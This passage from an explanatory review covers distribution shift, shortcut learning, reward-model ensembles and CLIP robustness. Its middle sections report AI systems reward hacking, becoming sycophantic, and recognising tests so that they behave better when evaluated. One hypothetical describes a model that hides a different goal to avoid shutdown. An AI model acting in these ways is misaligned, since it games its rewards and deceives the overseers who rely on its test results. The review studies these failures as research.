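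Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to distinguish these failures. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were seeking some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were reacting in fixed ways to what it encounters. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward and its path fits goal-seeking better. On a small grid, the method gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-seeking to an agent that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

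Shah and colleagues' definition is easier to apply. A model meets it if it could do the intended task in the new setting after a little tuning, but its actual behaviour fits some other goal. The model need not represent a goal internally or want anything. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were designed to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

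### Whether this is shortcut learning

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues treat image classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralization. On this view, Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network has the unintended goal of identifying the hospital. In their main text, however, they call goal misgeneralization a narrower problem within robustness, because it requires the system's behaviour to remain coherent.

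The case for a common explanation rests on the training data. Langosco and colleagues point out that CoinRun's levels do not determine which situations should be rewarded, just as a dataset may not determine which feature a classifier should use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that if a training environment does not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training can produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. The result does not establish how likely this is.

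After the shift, an agent that has lost its abilities can cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about much worse outcomes, which is the argument for treating it as a separate category. The usual remedies may also fail. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and estimating the reward for each. Better predictions would normally help under a shift, but if the reward estimates are systematically wrong, better predictions make the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

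The CoinRun policy meets Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, so it makes sense to treat goal misgeneralization as shortcut learning in agents when judging what a test score shows. The separate name is useful for discussing how much damage a failure could do.

### Reward models that agree until someone uses them

A game can award points for a coin, but no simple formula gives points for a helpful answer. Developers of language models therefore train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. For a prompt *x* with answers y₁ and y₂, a common method assumes

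P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))),

where *r* is the score. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance that people prefer the answer, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Held-out accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score.

Developers can use a reward model to pick the best of several answers, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. Both uses shift the answers towards whatever scores well, including answers unlike any that people compared to train the reward model. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward.

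In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether equally accurate reward models still agree under this pressure. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the models averaged 71.4% accuracy on comparisons of summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on comparisons of helpful answers (standard deviation 0.6 points).

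When two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen answers significantly lower scores than the model that had chosen them, which suggests that the models were not just choosing between about equally good answers. This gap persisted in larger models, but it was smaller between models from the same pretraining run. Reinforcement learning on the summaries made the reward models' rankings diverge further, especially when the researchers allowed the language model to move far from its starting point.

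Combining several reward models should help, since an answer that exploits an error in one may not score well on the others. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the summaries each method selected with those of the original language model. An automatic judge preferred the selected summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five from different pretraining runs. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared their errors. A separate language model that wasn't trained on that data also rated the ensembles higher, but its ratings showed more reward hacking than the judge's.

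Averaging can only remove errors that differ between models. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance *s*² and an independent part with variance *d*². The average of *k* models then has error variance

s² + d²/k.

If the shared and independent parts of the reward models' errors have equal variance, averaging five models cuts the total variance by 40%, and no number of models can cut it by more than half. Reinforcement learning can also push the language model towards the answers for which the shared error is largest.

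The researchers found several such errors. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, with similar shares among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. The comparisons provided little evidence for or against lists, so accuracy on held-out comparisons would barely have reflected the ensemble's preference for them. With the summary ensemble, summaries became twice as long. When the reward was for factual consistency, the model wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

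These models are small by current standards, but later work still faces shared errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less compute because their members share most of one network, and methods that average several reward models' parameters. It also notes that a single reward model can inherit systematic biases even after attempts to strengthen it. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that ensembles with a common pretrained network will miss many of the same errors, since even separate pretraining runs did not remove them all.

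### Training a model to agree with itself

Some developers rely less on human judgements by using consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar outputs across different samples or wordings of a prompt. In many versions, the model generates the examples it is then trained on, so if the model has learned a shortcut, those examples may contain it.

Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers would strengthen a common shortcut and weaken a rare one. If the model follows a shortcut in 70% of its answers, the majority of three independent answers will follow it 78% of the time. If it follows the shortcut in 30% of its answers, the majority will follow it 22% of the time.

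In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to have one of four faults, applied consistency training, and then measured the fault again.

| Fault before consistency training | Runs | Share of runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% |
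| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Spurious correlation in restaurant reviews | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) | 174 | 25% |

For the restaurant reviews, Africa and Mani kept only favourable reviews that mentioned the ambiance and unfavourable ones that did not. A model could therefore predict the rating just from whether a review mentioned the ambiance. They tested it on 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern. Consistency training had no systematic effect on the shortcut. In the methods where models generated their own training examples, the average change was less than four percentage points.

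The entrenchment in the paper's title is clearest for sycophancy, which also began as a shortcut. The models trained on about 20 arithmetic problems in which they confirmed a user's correct answer. The rules "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user says" fit these examples equally well. When users later proposed wrong answers, the models often agreed, and consistency training usually made this worse. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models but barely changed in the versions already trained to follow instructions.

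Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens sycophancy because sycophancy is a stable habit, while reward hacking takes many forms and breaks down more easily. This explanation does not obviously cover the restaurant reviews, where the shortcut is also a single simple rule. Voting or selection cannot explain all the results either, because training models on their own single most likely answers, with no selection, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and did not increase sycophancy. A developer would therefore have to measure each fault again after consistency training.

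### When a model can recognise the test

A test can differ from real use in ways that a model can detect. For example, safety tests might often feature invented companies and conveniently placed passwords. A model could learn a shortcut in which it treats these signs of a test as a cue to behave well, and it would then do well on every test that contains them.

Shah and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case with two models. One does its task as intended. The other pursues a different goal, but it behaves identically during training because it knows that its developers may shut it down if it acts badly. No score based on training behaviour can distinguish the two. A milder case requires no hidden goal, because a model may just have learned to be more careful with prompts that resemble tests.

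In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, increased during an experimental training run. This suggests that training can make such recognition more common. It does not show that the model behaves worse in deployment, just as a network's ability to identify a hospital did not prove that the pneumonia networks used that information. A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. It may also recognise tests without showing it, so counting visible signs could underestimate how often this happens.

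The possible effect on a test result is easy to calculate. Let *q* be the share of tests a model recognises, *u* its rate of bad behaviour in the tests it does not recognise, and *v* its rate in those it does. Then

measured rate = (1 − q)u + qv.

Suppose the model behaves badly in 10% of the tests it does not recognise as tests and never in those it does. If it went from recognising 2% of tests to recognising 20%, the measured rate of bad behaviour would fall from 9.8% to 8%. Its rate on similar tasks in deployment would stay at 10%, provided it never mistook real work for a test.

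That calculation assumes that the recognised tests are otherwise like the rest. The effect could be much larger if the model recognises mainly the tests in which it would have behaved badly. If it recognises 20% of the tests and behaves badly in 1% of all tests, it could behave badly in up to 21% of the same tasks without the signs of testing. To measure the effect for a given model, researchers would have to add or remove those signs while keeping the task the same, and compare the model's behaviour.

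## Whether a better test score still means better performance after a shift

Many of the failures described so far came from tests designed to expose a particular weakness. They show that a high held-out score can mislead, but not how often the higher-scoring of two models does worse on new data. Researchers have studied this by testing hundreds or thousands of models on the same shifts. Models with better held-out scores have usually done better after the shift too, though there are important exceptions.

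### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they repeated the process that had produced the original test pictures. They took 10,000 new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid workers on the same online platform to check which objects they showed. The new CIFAR-10 test set had 2,000 pictures.

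Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, as these examples from ImageNet show.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
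| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (older than deep networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The better and generally newer models lost slightly less accuracy on the new pictures. Each extra point of accuracy on the original ImageNet pictures went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was about 1.7. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the drop, that researchers had spent almost ten years tuning models to the same test pictures. If that were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had seen the most earlier results. Recht and colleagues add that reuse of the test set could still have inflated every score by the same amount.

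They think it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder. For each picture, they knew what share of workers had said it showed the object in question. They used these shares to build three test sets from the same pool of pictures, and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

| Average share of workers who selected each picture | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|
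| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

How the researchers chose among correctly labelled pictures therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points. That is as large as the whole range among the convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and a few models designed to match it. On all three new sets, accuracy still rose steadily with accuracy on the original set.

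### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity under larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a new input the label of the most similar training examples. The shifts included satellite images from later years, wildlife camera photographs from new places, and computer-generated objects under different lighting.

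On most of these shifts, a straight line closely described the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.98 for the satellite images and above 0.99 for several new versions of CIFAR-10. The line fit the results for the wildlife photographs less well, with an R² of 0.88 for pretrained models and 0.54 for models trained from scratch. On several of the other shifts, changing a network's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

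The line is straight only on a transformed scale. A rise from 50% to 51% and a rise from 98% to 99% are both one point, but the second halves the number of errors. The probit scale takes account of this by stretching the differences near 0% and 100%. It replaces an accuracy *a* with

z = Φ⁻¹(a),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2.

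In a hypothetical shift whose line has a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5, every model's score drops by half a unit on the probit scale.

| Held-out accuracy | Probit value | After subtracting 0.5 | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 63% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.83 | 97% |

The models rank in the same order after the shift, but their accuracy falls. A developer who uses the held-out scores to choose between the 90% and 95% models will pick the right one, and its lead grows from 5 points to 9. A developer who promises customers a 5% error rate, however, will be wrong, because the better model now fails about 13% of the time.

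Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty τ, that these difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that a model with skill *s* gets a picture right with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaging over all the pictures gives an accuracy with the probit value

z = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

For two test sets with different values of μ and σ, the same skill *s* appears in both equations. Eliminating it leaves

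z₂ = u z₁ + v, with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1),

which is a straight line. If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, the slope is 1 and the offset is negative, as in the invented example.

Recht and colleagues do not claim that this explanation is true. It assumes that the same pictures are hard for all models, which is false if one model recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass. A cow on sand is then easy for the first model and hard for the second, so one number for skill cannot describe both.

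### Effective robustness

If accuracy after a shift mostly follows from held-out accuracy, a training method that raises both may have done nothing special for robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure how far a model lies above the line. They fit a curve β to ordinary models, so that β(x) is the expected accuracy after the shift for a model with held-out accuracy *x*. The effective robustness of a model *f* is

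ρ(f) = accuracy after the shift − β(held-out accuracy).

In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate after the shift, but the first has higher effective robustness. On the invented line above, their expected accuracies after the shift would be 63% and 78%, so effective robustness is about +12 points for the first model and about −2 for the second.

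High effective robustness does not by itself make a model useful. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses can lift the model above the line. Suppose the model with 95% accuracy in testing and 87% after the invented shift guesses at random among ten classes half the time. Its accuracies fall to about 52% and 49%. The line predicts 33% after the shift for a model with 52% test accuracy, so this model's effective robustness is about +16 points, even though it has become much worse on both tests.

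To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much a new method changes a model's accuracy on the shifted data. For example, networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, which means the training made them less accurate on the shifted data on average.

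Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Most methods designed to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on unaltered photographs from new sources. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which the next section examines. Success on artificially altered pictures predicted success on the photographs from new sources weakly at best.

### Shifts without a line

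Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no precise line. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was only 0.44. The noise changed each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together. When they added noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. This fits their mathematical analysis, which predicts a line when the shift scales the existing variation in the data but not when it changes the pattern of that variation.

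A more serious exception is Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, used to train and test models that detect tumours. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95%, so a good held-out score was almost no help in predicting it. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Strong data augmentation reduced it considerably, but pretraining on ImageNet did not make the relation between the two accuracies any more regular.

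### When a better score predicts worse performance

Structural conflict should produce a downward-sloping line, because models that rely more on a spurious correlation gain accuracy in testing and lose it after the shift. Wenzel and colleagues never observed this pattern in a large study. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that such studies missed it because of the models they compared.

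Teney and colleagues took ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The in-distribution accuracies differed only slightly, so the researchers also trained versions with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Over this wider range, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell as in-distribution accuracy increased.

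The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions trained for ten passes. The points then formed a vertical band, with similar held-out scores and very different results at the new hospital. Wenzel and colleagues had seen the same thing. Researchers who keep only the version with the best held-out score will discard the versions that do better after the shift.

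Teney and colleagues found inverse relations of varying strength between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy after the shift in four of five further datasets, this time using standard training methods. For Waterbirds and a collection of scientific papers from different years, they compared the points in training where each accuracy was highest. Choosing the best point for one meant lower accuracy on the other. Some of that loss is inevitable, because chance alone will often make different points look best on two tests, but the downward trend on Camelyon17 does not depend on comparing the best points.

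Mistakes in the training labels can also reverse the relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy after a shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks to tell whether a coloured handwritten digit was below five, using images in which the colour partly predicted the label. They corrupted some of the labels and trained until the networks reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. They then tested the networks on new digits with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. When few training labels were wrong, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on these digits. When many were wrong, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse.

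They found the same reversal in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images in which the region predicted the label. With correct labels, the relation was positive despite this spurious correlation. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5, the relation became negative among networks that had memorised the whole training set. It weakened but stayed positive among networks that had not, for example because training stopped early.

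Memorisation matters because the relevant features point to the correct label. A model can reproduce a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of that example. Each detail has little effect on ordinary test examples, but a shift that changes many of them in the same direction can outweigh the relevant features. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. In the simplest case, the model gives *k* irrelevant features weights of equal size, 1 or −1, and the shift moves each feature against the model's answer by γ on average, with independent random variation of size σ. If *C* is the largest total that the model gives to any example it labels positive, and *k*γ is greater than *C*, the chance that the shift reverses a positive answer is at least

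1 − exp( −k(γ − C/k)² / 2σ² ).

With γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 10, the formula guarantees a reversal rate of at least 71% when *k* is 40 and more than 99.9% when *k* is 100. More training data can make the problem worse, because at the same rate of labelling mistakes, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with label noise, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy after the shift.

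The satellite experiment used far more label noise than a careful developer would accept, and the spurious correlations in both datasets were artificial. The results therefore show a cause of downward lines, but not how common such lines are.

### Subsets that the average hides

Even when the line slopes upwards for a whole test set, it may slope downwards for a large part of that set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method, OODSelect, to search for such parts. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, varying the type of network, the pretraining and the settings. They recorded each model's held-out accuracy and which out-of-distribution examples it got right.

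OODSelect then looks for the subset of a given size *S* on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with held-out accuracy. Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the program gives each example *j* a weight *sⱼ* between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

correlation(held-out accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)².

The last term, whose strength is λ, keeps the total weight close to *S*. Both accuracies are on the probit scale.

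The largest reversal was in chest X-rays. The models learned from four collections to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and Salaudeen and colleagues tested them on a fifth. On all 71,433 X-rays in the fifth collection, the correlation between the models' accuracy there and their accuracy on held-out X-rays from the first four was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 (77%), the correlation was −0.60. A more detailed table in the same paper gives −0.46 for a subset of that size, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the table gives −0.83 for a subset of 50,000.

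The next table uses those detailed results to show, for each dataset, the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues count as a reversal, which requires an ordinary correlation of −0.3 or lower. A few extreme models can dominate an ordinary correlation, so the last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the models' order.

| New data | Size of subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
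|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

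Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions don't change when they use rank correlations. That is true for the X-rays and the comments, but not for every dataset. On PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons have to recognise sketches, the rank correlation was positive for every subset of 50 or more pictures. It was also positive for the 60,000 images from hospital 5. In both cases, models with better test scores still tended to rank higher on the chosen subset, so these are poor examples of a reversal.

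A program free to choose among tens of thousands of examples could find a subset with the target pattern by chance. To guard against this, the researchers chose each subset using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20% and measured the correlation on the remaining 20%. The reversal persisted in the last group, where it should have vanished if the search had only exploited chance errors in the first. For the X-rays, it also persisted, though more weakly, when the groups contained different families of networks.

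Two other controls tested whether random subsets or difficult subsets would also reverse the correlation. Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays gave a correlation of 0.84, and so did the 55,000 that models most often got wrong. The difficulty control is less informative for small subsets. On the 1,000 hardest X-rays, the correlation was exactly zero, as it would be if every model had failed on all of them. On the 7,500 hardest, it was −0.44, so difficulty alone can produce a mild reversal, but OODSelect reached −0.98 at that size.

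Taori and colleagues had found a different effect of selection in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 on the standard ImageNet test scored close to guessing on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rose steeply among better models. This selection made the relationship between the two scores nonlinear, but it remained positive.

The controls make it hard to dismiss the X-ray result as an accident of the search, but they do not show that spurious correlations caused it. Differences in labelling standards between hospitals could also produce a reversal. The share of X-rays without abnormalities was almost the same in the chosen set as in the full set (39% and 38%), so the frequency of that label does not by itself explain the reversal. A category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, was somewhat more common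 in the chosen set (68%, compared with 61% in the full set), but that does not identify the cue.

A correlation also measures how regular a trend is, not how steep it is. Suppose a model with a better held-out score gets 73% of the chosen X-rays right and 80% of the rest, while a model with a worse score gets 75% and 50%. If the chosen X-rays make up 77% of the total, the better-scoring model is right more often overall (75% against 69%) and only slightly less often on most patients. A hospital would sensibly prefer it unless the patients it gets wrong are the ones who most need a correct answer. The hospital could not use OODSelect to find those patients in advance, because the method needs the correct label for every new X-ray.

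### Close scores on the same line

A regular trend across thousands of models may seem to contradict the seed experiments, in which held-out accuracy often said little about performance elsewhere. The difference lies mainly in how widely the models' held-out scores vary. Suppose that models scatter around the invented line with a standard deviation of *r* on the probit scale, and that their held-out accuracies have a standard deviation of *w* on that scale. For a line with a slope of 1,

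R² = w² / (w² + r²).

Suppose *r* is 0.1. In a varied collection of models, where about two-thirds have held-out accuracies between 66% and 95%, *w* is 0.6 and R² is 0.97. If the models are instead one network trained with different seeds, and all score within a few tenths of a point of 90%, *w* is about 0.01 and R² is 0.01. The scatter is the same in both cases. About two-thirds of the models that score 90% in testing would score between 75% and 81% after the shift, and held-out accuracy would not help predict which ones.

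By the same numbers, a large lead in testing is more likely to survive the shift than a small one. If the scatter follows a bell curve and is independent for each model, a model that scores 95% will stay ahead of one that scores 90% more than 99% of the time, but a model that scores 90.5% will do so only about 58% of the time. The ImageNet rankings fit this pattern, since the few models that swapped places had nearly equal scores.

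The amount of scatter depends on the shift. Copies of ResNet-50 differed little on ObjectNet, whereas copies of BERT differed widely on the word-overlap traps in HANS. Developers cannot estimate the scatter from held-out scores alone. They need results for several models in the new setting or a similar one, since Miller and colleagues found that when test accuracy and shifted accuracy follow a line on one shift, they often do on related shifts. Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs can sometimes help too. If a new hospital's slides produce as much scatter as those in Camelyon17, where models with equal test scores ranged from guessing to 95% accuracy, even a five-point lead in testing may be a very weak guide to which model will do better there.

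## Whether large-scale pretraining reduces the problem

Training on larger and more varied data was the main method that gave effective robustness in Taori and colleagues' tests. Developers usually do this during pretraining, which could reduce reliance on shortcuts in three ways. First, more varied data can cover inputs that would otherwise be out-of-distribution. A drawing of a cat, for example, is familiar to a model that has seen thousands of drawings. Second, pretraining can produce richer internal features. If a network already encodes an animal's shape, a classifier built on it can use shape from the start, instead of having to learn it while the grass also predicts the label. Third, a pretrained model needs little or no training on the task's own dataset, so it has less opportunity to learn correlations that hold only in that dataset.

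These explanations imply different behaviour on new inputs. If wider data accounts for all of the improvement, the model should fail again on kinds of picture missing from its training data, whereas richer features should help there too. Training less on the task's dataset does not protect the model against accidental correlations in the pretraining data.

### CLIP and its robustness

Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million pictures with captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers and another does the same for a caption. Training makes each picture's numbers more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with captions such as "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because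 it needs no labelled examples from the task's dataset.

The table shows the accuracy of a small version of OpenAI's CLIP and of an open copy trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. The figures come from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*

| Test pictures | OpenAI's CLIP | Open copy |
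|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original test | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 (Recht and colleagues' new photographs) | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| ObjectNet (unusual settings and positions) | 44.1% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 31.4% | 21.6% |

OpenAI's CLIP scored about 12 points lower than D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s on the original test but about 18 points higher on ObjectNet, although the two teams may have prepared the images differently.

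CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in the size of its training set, its use of language, its training loss and the kind of pictures it learned from. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined each difference separately as a possible explanation for CLIP's greater robustness. They ruled out size, language and the loss as causes of the large gain. Replacing ImageNet pictures with YFCC, a collection of photographs from Flickr, changed robustness substantially. They concluded that CLIP's robustness depends mainly on its training distribution, which leaves open which properties of that distribution help.

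### Sketches in the training data

One possibility is that training data scraped from the web already contains the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with a sketch's similarity to its training data, from about 35% on sketches with no close counterpart to as much as 69% on those with duplicates.

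Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how much of CLIP's advantage on sketches came from close matches in its training data. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training picture, then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures. A CLIP model retrained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14%. They concluded that close matches could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

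But removing the sketches most similar to the test images leaves other sketches in the training data. A model could learn from these how drawings depict objects, and so recognise a test drawing of a dog without having seen a close match. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, re-examined a version of the earlier experiment's data from which they had removed close matches to six test sets. At least 6.4% of it, or around 11 million pictures, was still sketches, paintings and other renditions.

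This time they tried to remove all renditions. They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures and 12,000 test pictures by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. They required the classifiers to be right about at least 98% of the pictures assigned to each category, which meant discarding most of the collection as uncertain. This left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets. The table gives average accuracy for CLIP models trained on 57 million pictures each.

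| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs did not fall. The discarded pictures are unlikely to explain the difference, because the mixed set in the second row did not contain them either. The drop in accuracy on renditions was about the same at every size from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so there was no sign that training on more photographs would eventually work as well for recognising drawings as training on drawings does.

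Wider data explains much of CLIP's success on sketches, but richer features also contributed. Models that began with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so something they learned from photographs carried over. The model trained only on photographs kept its effective robustness on ObjectNet and other unusual photographs, so this part of CLIP's advantage did not depend on having seen drawings. It could still depend on the web's greater variety of ordinary photographs.

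A shop that wants to classify customers' drawings benefits from a model trained on drawings, regardless of why CLIP scores well on them. The reason matters when someone uses that score to predict how CLIP will perform on pictures that are rare on the web, such as scans from a new medical device.

### What fine-tuning can undo

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model to make it more accurate on one task, but this can make the model less robust. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) describes the problem. A very small network shows how this can happen.

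Suppose pretraining has produced the feature *h* = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and a new last layer multiplies *h* by a weight *v*. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, so *v* = 1 would be right for every input. But x₂ is always zero in the fine-tuning data. If *v* starts at 0 and training adjusts all the weights together in small steps to reduce the squared error, *v* changes in proportion to b₁ and b₁ in proportion to *v*. This keeps *v*² − b₁² at its starting value of −1. Training stops when *v*b₁ = 1, which gives b₁ ≈ 1.27 and *v* ≈ 0.79.

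The network is now right on all the fine-tuning data. But fine-tuning changed only b₁ and left b₂ at 1, because no example involved x₂, so a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 gets an output of 0.79 instead of 1. Training only the last layer first would have set *v* to 1, leaving no error to distort b₁ afterwards.

Some fine-tuning methods preserve more of what pretraining provided. In linear probing followed by full fine-tuning, developers train the last layer alone and then the whole network. They can also start the last layer from CLIP's zero-shot classifier. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, note that such methods can improve on ordinary fine-tuning in some cases. However, pretraining may not have provided protection against a shortcut in the new data.

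### Extrapolation or bias

Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data. They begin with a linear classifier whose total for an input *x* is w·x. For labels *y* of +1 or −1, training minimises the logistic loss

L(w) = Σ ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)).

Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

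Σ y x / (1 + e^(y w·x)),

which is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. If the inputs never vary in some direction, no step can move the weights in that direction. In the directions where the inputs do vary, the loss has a single lowest point, provided that the data is noisy enough for a minimum to exist, and training reaches it from any start. The final weights are therefore

ŵ = w* + (the part of the starting weights perpendicular to every training input),

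where w* depends only on the training data. Pretraining can change only the second term. It therefore has no effect on inputs made up of the directions in which the training data varied, but it can matter a great deal for inputs that vary in some new direction.

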